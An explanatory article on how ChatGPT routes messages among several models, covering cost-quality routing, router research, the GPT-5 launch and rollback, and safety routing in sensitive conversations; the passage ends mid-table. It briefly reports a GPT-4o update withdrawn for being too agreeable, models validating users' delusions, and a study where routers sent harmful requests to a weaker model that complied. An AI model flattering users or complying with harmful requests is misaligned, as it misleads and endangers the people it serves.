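# Automatic routing among several models behind one chatbot name

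## What does it mean to put several models behind one chatbot name?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product that includes more than the AI model that writes its answers. A model is a single trained AI system with its own parameters, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The product also includes the instructions that the company adds to each conversation, the filters, the interface and often a router, which selects the model that handles each message. When a company puts several models behind one name, two messages sent a minute apart in the same window can go to models with different abilities and safety records.

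OpenAI made this arrangement the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, with GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the release's safety tests and safeguards, describes a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them in real time. "GPT-5" was therefore the name of the whole system. The models inside it had their own labels, which few users saw: gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, a mini version of each, and a still smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano for developers. A sixth label, gpt-5-thinking-pro, referred to gpt-5-thinking run with extra parallel computation.

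A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers, which costs more and takes longer. Such models have become more common, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A thinking level sets how much of this reasoning a model does. The two are easy to confuse because a company can offer "more thinking" either by switching to another model or by raising the level on the same one. In late October 2026, ChatGPT did both. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol ran at four levels, from Instant to Extra High, while the top setting, Pro, used a different model, GPT-6 Astra. The menu showed "GPT-6" for all five settings. People on the free plan got GPT-5.6 Luna.

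Even a model's name can cover more than one system. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced a version of the model for everyday chats and left another version, under the same name, in Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and for programming. If the update changed the learned parameters, as this kind of tuning usually does, the two versions are separate models.

### Four ways a message reaches a model

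The simplest way is to let the user choose. When a ChatGPT Plus subscriber moves the Thinking slider to High, GPT-6 Sol answers after extended reasoning.

Capability routing means choosing a model, or a thinking level, by how hard the request seems and what an answer costs. On ChatGPT Business, the plan for companies, ChatGPT can add reasoning to a message while the menu still shows Instant, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains. By September 2026, OpenAI had ended automatic switching to deeper reasoning on its personal plans. Among Enterprise and Edu workspaces, only those with a specialised medical set-up still have it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

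Safety routing means choosing a model because the message or conversation looks sensitive or risky. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described a router that sent messages showing acute distress to GPT-5 Instant when the user was on an older, non-reasoning model. A company can use a safeguard classifier, a separate program that scores messages for risk, to trigger a block or a change of model. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, compared safety routing to the routing of questions that need extra thought. He added that the switch is temporary and applies message by message. The two kinds of routing work in the same way but have different purposes, and safety routing can override a model that the user picked deliberately.

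Limit fallback is a switch to another, usually smaller, model once a user's allowance runs out. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically moves them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium.

All of this can happen in one conversation. A subscriber might start on Pro by choice, run out of messages, continue on the fallback model and then write something that triggers a safety switch.

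### How a capability router weighs quality against cost

An operator with a fixed budget wants the best answers that the budget will buy. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, treated this as an optimisation problem: maximise the average quality of the answers while keeping the average cost per message under a limit. They proved that the best policy gives every available model a score on every message,

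score = q − λc

and sends the message to the model with the highest score. Here q is the quality that the router predicts for that model's answer, c is the predicted cost, and λ (lambda) is the price that the operator puts on each unit of cost. When two models tie, the router can split such messages between them at random, in whatever proportion uses up the budget exactly.

The router has to predict both q and c because it chooses a model before any has answered. To predict q, an operator can train a small classifier on past questions with known outcomes. To predict c, it can combine the length of the message, the typical length of a model's answers and the price of running the model. The operator sets λ according to its budget. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) explains that when λ is zero, the budget is unlimited and the router always chooses the model with the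 best expected answer. When λ is high, the router puts low cost ahead of accuracy.

An invented example shows how much depends on that one number. The fast model costs 1 unit per answer and the reasoning model costs 10. The router predicts a quality of 0.80 for the fast model and 0.85 for the reasoning model on an easy question, and 0.40 and 0.85 on a hard one.

| Question | λ | Score of the fast model | Score of the reasoning model | Model that answers |
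|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 | 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 | Fast |
| Hard | 0.02 | 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 | 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 | Reasoning |
| Easy | 0.06 | 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 | 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 | Fast |
| Hard | 0.06 | 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34 | 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 | Fast |

The reasoning model costs 9 units more than the fast model, so the router chooses it only when its lead in quality is larger than 9λ. On the hard question the lead is 0.45, so the router switches to the fast model once λ passes 0.05. On the easy question the lead is 0.05, so it switches once λ passes about 0.006. Between those two values, the router sends the easy question to the fast model and the hard one to the reasoning model, which is what people usually imagine a router doing. Above 0.05, it sends both questions to the fast model.

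The operator can change what users get without changing any model. For example, if it raises λ from 0.02 to 0.06, perhaps because demand is high, the expected quality of the answer to a hard question falls from 0.85 to 0.40.

The rule can choose the wrong model when its predictions are wrong. If the router in the example wrongly expected a quality of 0.70 from the fast model on the hard question, that model would score 0.68 at λ = 0.02 and beat the reasoning model's 0.65, but its answer would be worth only 0.40. Dekoninck and colleagues stress that routing fails when the quality estimates are wrong, while errors in the cost estimates matter less.

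### What research on routers has found

The idea began as a way to save money. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared twelve commercial models whose prices differed by up to a factor of a hundred, and built a cascade in which a cheap model answers first, a small program scores the answer, and a more expensive model gets the question only if the score is too low. In a test on financial news headlines, the cascade kept the answer from the cheap model GPT-J if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the question to J1-L and kept that answer if it scored above 0.37. The remaining questions went to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate. In the best case, it matched the strongest single model at 98% lower cost.

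A cascade makes a chatbot's user wait while models produce answers that nobody will read. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) chose the model before any had answered. They trained routers to predict how likely a strong model was to beat a weak one on a given question, using about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. If the probability fell below a threshold, the weak model answered. Raising the threshold has much the same effect as raising λ. Routing this way cut costs by more than half on public benchmarks, with little loss of quality.

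Later comparisons have been less favorable to routing. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on the same data, drawn from 33 models and 21 datasets. The best method either raised average accuracy by up to 4% over the best single model, GPT-5, or matched GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. Several others, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did worse than sending everything to GPT-5, although OpenRouter chose from a different pool of models.

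The methods also perform similarly. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them on five benchmarks, and the top five differed by 0.22 percentage points on average. The best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would know in advance which models will get each question right. Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are good overall and miss the exceptions. On four of the five benchmarks, questions that only a few models could answer made up at most 16% of the total but accounted for more than half of the shortfall. More than ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points.

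Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *LLMRouter*. On their benchmark, which adds images, video and long conversations to the usual text questions, trained routers beat the best single model by a relative 14.6%. No router was best everywhere, and simpler designs did better when budgets were tight. The pool of models probably explains part of the difference from Li and colleagues' result. Feng and colleagues found that always using the largest model gave mediocre results, because smaller models got many questions right that it got wrong. A router has far more to gain in such a pool than in one with a dominant model.

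None of these figures measures what a chatbot's users would notice. *RouteJudge* (2026) points out that such benchmarks test whether the router picked the model with the best score, while real users may weigh quality, price and speed differently. The savings still look real, but routers also seem weak at choosing a model for individual messages. They can tell a programming task from small talk, but are much less reliable at spotting a question that needs a different model from the rest of its category.

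That weakness matters more in a router meant for safety, because its purpose is to handle unusual messages. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, trained routers to pick the model least likely to produce harmful output, then tested them on categories of harmful request that were absent from the training data. They also made the usual comparison with a single model fairer. Li and colleagues had picked their best single model after seeing the results, which no operator can do. When Bhatti and Vaddina picked the single model from the training data alone, the routers no longer did worse than it, but they did only slightly better. With two models to choose from, the single model produced harmful output on 23.0% of requests on average, and routing lowered that by 0.7 percentage points. With 44 models, the single model's rate was 11.3%, and routing lowered it by 3.1 points. In 91% of the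 two-model trials, the router sent every new request to the same model that an operator would have picked without it.

### What was tested, and what answered

A router that optimises quality and cost does not take safety into account unless somebody builds it into q. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three open-source routers on 50 harmful requests. Two of the routers sent more than 90% of the requests to the weaker model, which complied with such requests, while the stronger model refused them when they were stated plainly. This happened because the routers had learned to save the expensive model for categories such as mathematics and code. The models in the test are old by now, but this mechanism does not depend on their age.

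Anyone reading a safety claim about a routed chatbot therefore needs to know whether the developer tested each model separately, only the main ones, or the whole product with the router running. If a fast model mishandles 2% of sensitive messages in a test and a reasoning model mishandles 0.5%, both figures can be correct and the product's own rate still unknown. That rate depends on how many sensitive messages each model receives and whether the router tends to send the fast model the ones it handles worst. When a particular answer goes wrong or goes well, the person who received it needs to know which model produced it, at which thinking level, and in which of the four ways the message reached that model.

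## How did the GPT-5 router choose a model, and why did OpenAI scale it back?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, each message in ChatGPT went to one of four models. The router chose between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, and the usage limit determined whether the user got the full-sized model or its mini version.

The router weighed the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools that an answer would need and the user's stated intent. A request to debug a program is a different type of conversation from small talk, and a question about today's news needs a web search. Users could state their intent with phrases such as "think hard about this", which let them steer the router without opening a menu. The router had to guess the rest, and complexity is probably the hardest to guess. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI's router was better at this than the academic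 ones, because the company did not disclose its architecture or training methods, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*.

### What the training signals reward

OpenAI said it kept training the router on three signals from real use: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. It did not explain how it combined these signals, each of which rewards something different.

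If a subscriber gets a quick answer, finds it thin and asks again with GPT-5 Thinking selected, the router can treat its first choice as a mistake and send similar questions to the reasoning model next time. If someone gives up waiting and goes back to the fast model, the router can learn to send similar questions there instead. This signal trains the router to predict which model users would have picked themselves, but it comes only from people who use the model menu. At launch, only paying users had that menu, and few of them had been choosing reasoning models, so the router was learning how to serve everybody else from a small group of practised users.

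Preference rates cover more people, but they reward answers that people like, which may be because an answer is friendly, fast or confident as well as because it is right. OpenAI had already seen that people's liking for an answer can differ from its quality. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the answers were too agreeable, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Measured correctness corrects for this where an answer can be checked, as in mathematics or programming, but it offers much less guidance on a question such as whether to leave a job.

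None of these signals measures an answer's safety or cost, so OpenAI must have set the trade-off between quality and cost somewhere else, in a parameter like the λ in the routing formula. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, referred to a "decision boundary" that OpenAI could adjust, presumably the point at which the router switches from the fast model to the reasoning model.

### A launch without the old menu

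Few people defended the model menu that the router replaced. Subscribers had to choose among names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which gave little hint of what each model was for. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that Altman had called the menu a "very confusing mess" before the launch. Willison (2025) added in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that many people had stayed on GPT-4o, by then a year old, because it was the default.

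OpenAI removed eight older models from ChatGPT at the same time, without advance notice. Reopened conversations with GPT-4o continued in GPT-5, and those with o3 continued in GPT-5 Thinking. Paying users could still choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, but free users had to use whichever model the router selected.

On August 8, Altman wrote that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been out of action for part of the previous day, and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios reported in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) that some questions that needed the reasoning model had not reached it. Axios also judged the fast model a much smaller advance than the reasoning model, so the fault left people with the less impressive of the two. Users posted GPT-5's mistakes, including a failure to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, which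 VentureBeat described. Such examples do not show how much the fault worsened GPT-5's answers, since a working router might also have sent a one-line sum to the fast model. Altman promised to adjust the router's decision boundary as well as repair it, which suggests that it had been choosing badly even when it worked.

Many of the complaints had little to do with routing. Goldman reported that people had used the old models as therapists, friends and romantic partners, and Willison quoted a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and emotional nuance. A perfect router could not have helped these users, because GPT-4o was no longer among the models it could choose. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

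Experienced users did complain about the router itself. Willison noted that it made ChatGPT less predictable, because the choice of model can change an answer a great deal. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was already advising people to select Thinking themselves where they could, or to add "think harder" to the prompt. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, suspected but could not confirm that the router sometimes split one question between models and produced answers that contradicted themselves. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the router suggests this.

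OpenAI restored the model menu, which the router was supposed to make unnecessary, within five days of launching GPT-5. Altman announced on August 8 that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. By August 12, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, all paying users could select it from the menu, alongside three settings for GPT-5: Auto, Fast and Thinking. Another setting added older models such as o3. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch, and Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributed the reversal to complaints about the new model's colder personality. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, when OpenAI retired it together with the original GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking.

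Users may protest the loss of a familiar model even when no router is involved. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). By then, OpenAI had already stopped switching automatically to reasoning on its personal plans. The anger of August 2025 is therefore weak evidence that people disliked routing itself.

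### Why free users lost the router

Three days after the launch, Altman wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Dataconomy reported that he gave the figures to explain why OpenAI was raising its usage limits. Some of the increase among subscribers may have come from people who selected Thinking themselves, particularly once the limits went up. Free users had no model menu, so the router is the most likely cause of the increase among them.

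A router that sends even a few messages to a reasoning model costs more than a fast model alone, which is what almost everyone on ChatGPT's free plan had been using. The usual argument that routing saves money compares it with sending every question to the strongest model.

The earlier example used invented prices of 1 unit for a fast answer and 10 for a reasoned one. At those prices, if 1% of messages go to the reasoning model, the average cost is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 units. If 7% do, the average cost is 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 10 = 1.63 units, which is about half as much again. Altman's percentages are shares of users, not messages, so the real increase could have been quite different.

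On December 11, 2025, when it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking in the tools menu. OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice".

WIRED reported other motives, which The Decoder summarised in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, a key measure of success for OpenAI, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. The Decoder also pointed to the cost of sending more questions to expensive models. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that routing might return for them once the technology improved. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest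 Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change mainly as a way to save money, on the theory that most free users would never check which model they had.

Speed and cost explain the change more convincingly than "choice" alone. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro users, whose subscriptions help pay for the extra computing. Free users could already select Thinking by hand, so the change removed one option and added none. An on–off switch for routing would have given them more choice, and OpenAI offered subscribers one three months later. However, the claim about daily use comes from one unnamed person, and OpenAI released no figures to check it. Even if the claim is right, fewer daily users would show that people disliked waiting, not whether the slower answers were better.

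### How the controls changed in 2026

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, but the menu that OpenAI introduced on March 17, 2026 made it less prominent. The menu offered Instant, Thinking and, on some plans, Pro, but no longer listed Auto alongside them. To let ChatGPT switch from Instant to Thinking by itself, subscribers had to turn on "Auto-switch to Thinking" in a panel called Configure, unless their last chat had used Auto, in which case the setting was already on. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* described routing as a long-running problem for OpenAI, because many users suspected the company of sending expensive requests to cheaper models to save money.

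Altman's figures are evidence against that suspicion for users overall, because the router greatly increased the number of people who got a reasoning model. But someone who had used o3 for everything and then left GPT-5 on its default setting might well have received less reasoning than before.

In April, OpenAI moved the menu from the top of the screen to next to the box where people type. According to TechRadar, few people had known about it in its old position. TechRadar also noticed that Instant ran GPT-5.3 at the time, while Thinking ran GPT-5.5, so an automatic switch could move a message to a different generation of model as well as to a slower one.

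OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes how switching worked in the next generation. ChatGPT could move a message from Instant to Thinking if it looked complex, without counting it against the user's allowance of Thinking messages. A Plus subscriber could fit 256,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) into one conversation on Thinking, against 32,000 on Instant. But OpenAI specified that the larger limit applied only when the user selected Thinking manually, so messages that were switched automatically may have had a lower limit.

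On June 10, OpenAI renamed the thinking-time settings. Standard became Medium, Extended became High, and Heavy became Extra High, which was available only on Pro plans. OpenAI also removed the lightest setting and moved automatic switching to the general settings, where users could choose whether Instant should switch to Medium when a question needed more thinking.

On September 14, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro users worldwide, and removed the related "Higher intelligence" setting from the website for those plans. ChatGPT could still switch models for safety. OpenAI gave no reason in its release note. One plausible reason is that the models had changed, so subscribers no longer had to switch models to get more reasoning.

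### What still switches automatically

ChatGPT Business still offered automatic reasoning in late November 2026, and the Higher intelligence setting controlled it, according to OpenAI's help page on GPT-6.

ChatGPT also still switches users to another model when they reach a message limit, and for much of 2026 users could not select these fallback models from the menu. In March, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for subscribers who used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking messages. GPT-5.3 Instant Mini became the fallback for GPT-5.3 Instant in April, and GPT-5.5 Instant Mini replaced it in July. Ordinary users could reach these limits. Under GPT-5.5, a Plus subscriber could send 160 messages in three hours before ChatGPT switched to the mini version.

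By November, the rules differed by plan. A subscriber who reached a Thinking limit might continue on "another available model", which OpenAI did not name. On the $200 plan, OpenAI did name the fallback from GPT-6 Pro, which was GPT-5.6 Thinking. Free and Go users had no fixed limit on everyday text chats, subject to abuse safeguards, so they needed a fallback less. Their default, GPT-5.6 Luna, was already the fastest and cheapest model in its family.

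Limit fallbacks, which switch users to another model when their allowance runs out, have attracted much less anger than the router, although they can lower the quality of an answer just as much. Unlike a router, which is meant to match the model to the question, a fallback applies to whatever message comes next, even a question about drug doses.

### The plan for a single model

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it planned to merge its fast and reasoning models into a single model "in the near future". A first step was GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, which did a little reasoning on harder questions, though a router still chose between it and GPT-5.1 Thinking. This moved part of the decision about when to reason from the router to the model. A model that has started working on a problem has more information about its difficulty than a router that has only the question.

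In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider to control how much GPT-5.6 Sol thinks. OpenAI wrote that moving it up should feel like giving the model more time, not like switching to a different mode. OpenAI stated in the Chinese version of the announcement that the same model now handled both instant answers and deep reasoning for these subscribers. But Ravi Teja KNTS reported in *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* that the Instant setting still ran on GPT-5.5, so the change may have arrived in stages.

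With GPT-6, in October 2026, one model clearly served several thinking levels. Set beside the launch of GPT-5, the arrangement looks like this:

| Plan and request | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, quick answer | gpt-5-main | GPT-6 Sol at Instant |
| Paid, more reasoning | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-6 Sol at Medium, High or Extra High |
| Pro option | gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation | GPT-6 Astra |
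| Free, quick answer | gpt-5-main | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Free, more reasoning | gpt-5-thinking, if the router chose it | GPT-5.6 Luna, if the user selects Think |

OpenAI has therefore carried out only part of its plan. It merged the fast and reasoning models, which made the original router largely unnecessary, but it has since divided its models in other ways. In 2025, free users and subscribers shared the same main models, and subscribers paid for more messages and more control. By autumn 2026, the two groups used different models. The Pro option also moved to its own model. When GPT-6.2 began to reach ChatGPT in November, it served the options from Instant to Extra High, while Pro stayed on GPT-6 Astra.

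OpenAI announced in its October 7 release note that free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna, but its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for the free plan in late November. The table uses the help page's listing because it is more recent.

In interviews with Goldman in August 2025, two people predicted how routing would develop. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the software company Anyscale, thought it would last because a company can upgrade one part of such a system without retraining the rest. The researcher Aiden Chaoyang He predicted that developers would alternate between linking specialised models and merging them, depending on engineering costs, computing power and business pressure. So far the second prediction looks better, because OpenAI merged the models that one customer might use for different questions but kept separate models for customers who pay different amounts.

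### Automatic or manual choice

The best argument for routing is that people rarely chose a reasoning model themselves. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users did so on a given day, and only 7% of Plus subscribers, who were paying partly for access to such models. Some of the rest had no hard questions, but that is unlikely to be true of nearly all of them. Many probably did not know what the other models were for. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI promised that users would no longer need to find the "right" model. For someone who never opens a menu, routing may be the only way to get a carefully reasoned answer. When OpenAI introduced the slider in August 2026, The Decoder doubted that more controls would help, given how widely users had ignored the old ones.

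That argument depends on the router recognising hard questions, and on people wanting to wait for the answers. OpenAI can test both by comparing routed and unrouted answers to the same questions, but the public evidence is mainly usage figures. These show that many more people received reasoning, but not how many of them needed it or how often the router missed someone who did. The best routers in the academic results still fell well short of a perfect one, which gives some reason for doubt.

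Manual choice is more predictable, which matters most to people who use ChatGPT for work and know what they need. It also removes a conflict of interest. An operator that chooses the model also pays to run it, and users cannot easily check whether it chose a cheaper model because that model suited their question or to save money.

But choosing a setting manually gives users less control than it appears to. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened Extended by accident and did not restore it until February 4, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it for more than three weeks. OpenAI has also cautioned that thinking times are not directly comparable between models. The same label can also mean different things on different plans. When GPT-5.4 mini came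 out in March, free users who selected Thinking got that small model, which subscribers received only after using up their allowance.

The compromise for Plus and Pro users from March to September 2026 was probably better than either extreme. ChatGPT could add reasoning when a question seemed to need it, and anyone who disliked this could turn it off. However, OpenAI had to pay for reasoning that did not count against anyone's allowance. A model that adjusts its own thinking may eventually do the same without a router, and GPT-5.1 Instant already did so to a small degree. Until then, free users are roughly where they were before August 2025, but with a much better default model. They have a Think button, which most of them will seldom use if old habits hold.

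## How does ChatGPT switch models in sensitive conversations?

On September 2, 2025, less than four weeks after launching GPT-5, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it planned to use its router to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The announcement's only example was a conversation in which the system detects signs of acute distress. Until then, the router had chosen models only for people who didn't select one themselves.

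The plan followed several deaths and other crises involving people who used ChatGPT. A week earlier, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to explain its safety work sooner than it had intended. Bellan reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (2025) that the company faced a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bellan also linked the new measures to incidents in which some of ChatGPT's models had validated users' delusions. According to OpenAI, a court has since brought a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT together in one California proceeding. The claims in these suits are allegations, and the number of suits does not establish what part a chatbot played in any one death.

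### Why OpenAI chose reasoning models

OpenAI chose reasoning models for these conversations because it trains them with a method called deliberative alignment. In its tests, models trained this way followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted adversarial prompts, which are messages designed to get around a model's rules.

In most safety training, a model learns the rules indirectly, from examples of good and bad answers or from scores on its own answers. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

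OpenAI first gives a reasoning model a difficult request and the relevant rules. The model writes out its reasoning, citing the rules that apply, and then answers. A grading model that also has the rules scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the best ones as training examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts, so that a model trained on the examples has to recall them. Finally, the trained model answers many more requests, and the grader rewards it for answers that follow the rules.

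Suppose a user describes feeling hopeless all week and then asks a factual question about a medicine. A fast model may treat the last message as an ordinary question. A model trained by deliberative alignment can use its intermediate text to connect the two messages, recall the self-harm rule and work out how it applies.

This argument for routing is incomplete because tests of rule-following and resistance to manipulation mostly measure whether a model refuses what it should refuse. People in distress are rarely trying to trick a chatbot, and they may need a good conversation more than a refusal. Following rules consistently also helps only if the rules are good, and OpenAI was still changing its rules for these situations. On October 27, 2025, it extended the self-harm section of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to cover signs of delusions and mania.

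### One message, step by step

OpenAI has described the safety router only in outline, but its statements and users' reports are enough to trace how the router handles a message. For example, a subscriber might select GPT-4o to help with a short story, then write that she has stopped sleeping and feels hopeless.

ChatGPT checks the user's message for signs of distress. OpenAI wrote in its September announcement that the router chooses a model based on the context of the conversation, so the check probably covers earlier messages as well as the latest one. A safeguard classifier could make this check by flagging any message whose score passes a threshold.

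If the system flags the message, the router sends it to a different model, presumably with the conversation so far, since the reply would otherwise make little sense. The model menu may not change to show the switch. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, reported that the menu still showed GPT-4o while a system message named GPT-5 as the model that had responded.

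The other model then writes the reply. OpenAI wants these replies to calm the conversation and direct people to real-world help when appropriate.

When the subscriber sends another message, the router chooses a model again, and GPT-4o answers if nothing raises concern. The conversation GPT-4o receives now includes the other model's reply, and GPT-4o may continue in that tone or return directly to the story.

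Switching models for one message at a time limits the disruption, but a person's distress continues after the message that revealed it. If the subscriber's next message is only "ok, thanks", a router that gave most weight to the latest text would return her to GPT-4o at once. In 2026, OpenAI described updates that help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time through subtle or changing cues. Better recognition would help a router with this problem, but the updates do not necessarily mean that ChatGPT now keeps a flagged conversation with another model for longer.

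In the same account, OpenAI contrasted the hundreds of millions of safe interactions people have with ChatGPT every day with the much rarer cases that need caution. This imbalance makes false alarms hard to avoid. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages show acute distress, and that a classifier flags 90 of them along with 1% of the rest. It then flags 999 messages by mistake, so only about one switch in twelve involves a person in distress. A stricter threshold might cut the mistakes to 100 but catch only 60 real cases.

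The right threshold for switching models depends on how bad each kind of error is. A missed crisis could contribute to a death, which is worse than the spoiled conversation that may follow a needless switch. Anyone who weighs the errors this way will accept many needless switches, and the users who experience them will think the router reacts to trivial remarks.

### What users noticed in September 2025

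OpenAI began testing the system on the last weekend of September, and users discovered it before the company explained it. People who had selected GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their messages. Some looked at the technical data that comes with ChatGPT's replies and saw an undocumented label, gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder reported that users had also found the label gpt-5-a-t-mini, apparently for requests that might involve something illegal. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints from paying users who lost their preferred model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive.

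Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that weekend in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He acknowledged the "strong reactions" and confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. He wrote that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such contexts.

That sounds much wider than "acute distress", which describes a person's condition rather than the topic of a text. A nurse who asks how to talk to suicidal patients raises a sensitive topic without being in distress, and someone in acute distress may write only about a missed train. A router designed to detect distress should try to tell these people apart, while one that detects sensitive topics would switch models for the nurse but not for the other person.

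The Decoder treated Turley's statement as an extension of the original plan, while Turley presented it as something OpenAI had already mentioned. The September 2 announcement partly supports him, because it gave acute distress as an example of a sensitive conversation and didn't limit the term to such cases. But because the only example was an emergency, few readers would have expected ordinary emotional messages to count. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

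### A user's analysis of the triggers

The most detailed evidence about the triggers came from a user. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, which the tester called "Nexus", and published the raw data. The technical data showed which model had answered and that automatic switching was on. The paper covers messages meant for GPT-5's automatic setting, so it is not direct evidence about people who had chosen GPT-4o.

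Some of the messages that went to gpt-5-chat-safety look harmless, such as a contented remark to Nexus and a question about how Nexus's view differed from that of the underlying language model. Lex also found that two similar requests went to different models. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the selected model, GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to gpt-5-chat-safety.

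Lex inferred from these observations that any emotional or persona-based message triggers the router, and that its real purpose is to police personal relationships with the chatbot. The data cannot support such broad conclusions. The paired messages differ in two ways, because the rerouted one contains both praise and a name. They also presumably came at different points in a conversation, and earlier messages may have affected the result. Lex reported no repeated trials of the same message, and 48 exchanges with one invented persona are weak evidence of how the router treated anyone else. The Decoder repeated Lex's finding that harmless messages often set off the switch and added that other users had confirmed similar results, but its article drew on Lex's analysis and is not a separate test.

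A router designed to detect only acute distress could have produced the same record through false alarms, especially in a conversation full of affection for a named persona. Still, Lex's guess about its purpose is plausible. Turley wrote that the goal was to give answers in line with the Model Spec, and OpenAI's October revision of that document added a section discouraging language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI was therefore addressing attachment to ChatGPT in its safety rules within a month of the discovery, though this doesn't show whether the router was already designed to detect it.

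The label is also ambiguous, since it could refer to a separately trained model or to an existing model with different instructions. The word "chat" suggests a fast model, because OpenAI later offered GPT-5.1 Instant to developers as gpt-5.1-chat-latest and the reasoning version as gpt-5.1. If the same convention applied in September, Lex's messages did not go to a reasoning model, even though OpenAI had promised one in its September 2 announcement and Bellan named GPT-5-thinking as the destination. Turley's wording is consistent with either a fast model or a reasoning model.

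### Which model receives the messages

OpenAI changed its account of the destination within days of Turley's statement, and its later statements became less specific.

| Date of statement | What triggers a switch | Which model answers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2025 | Some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress | A reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking |
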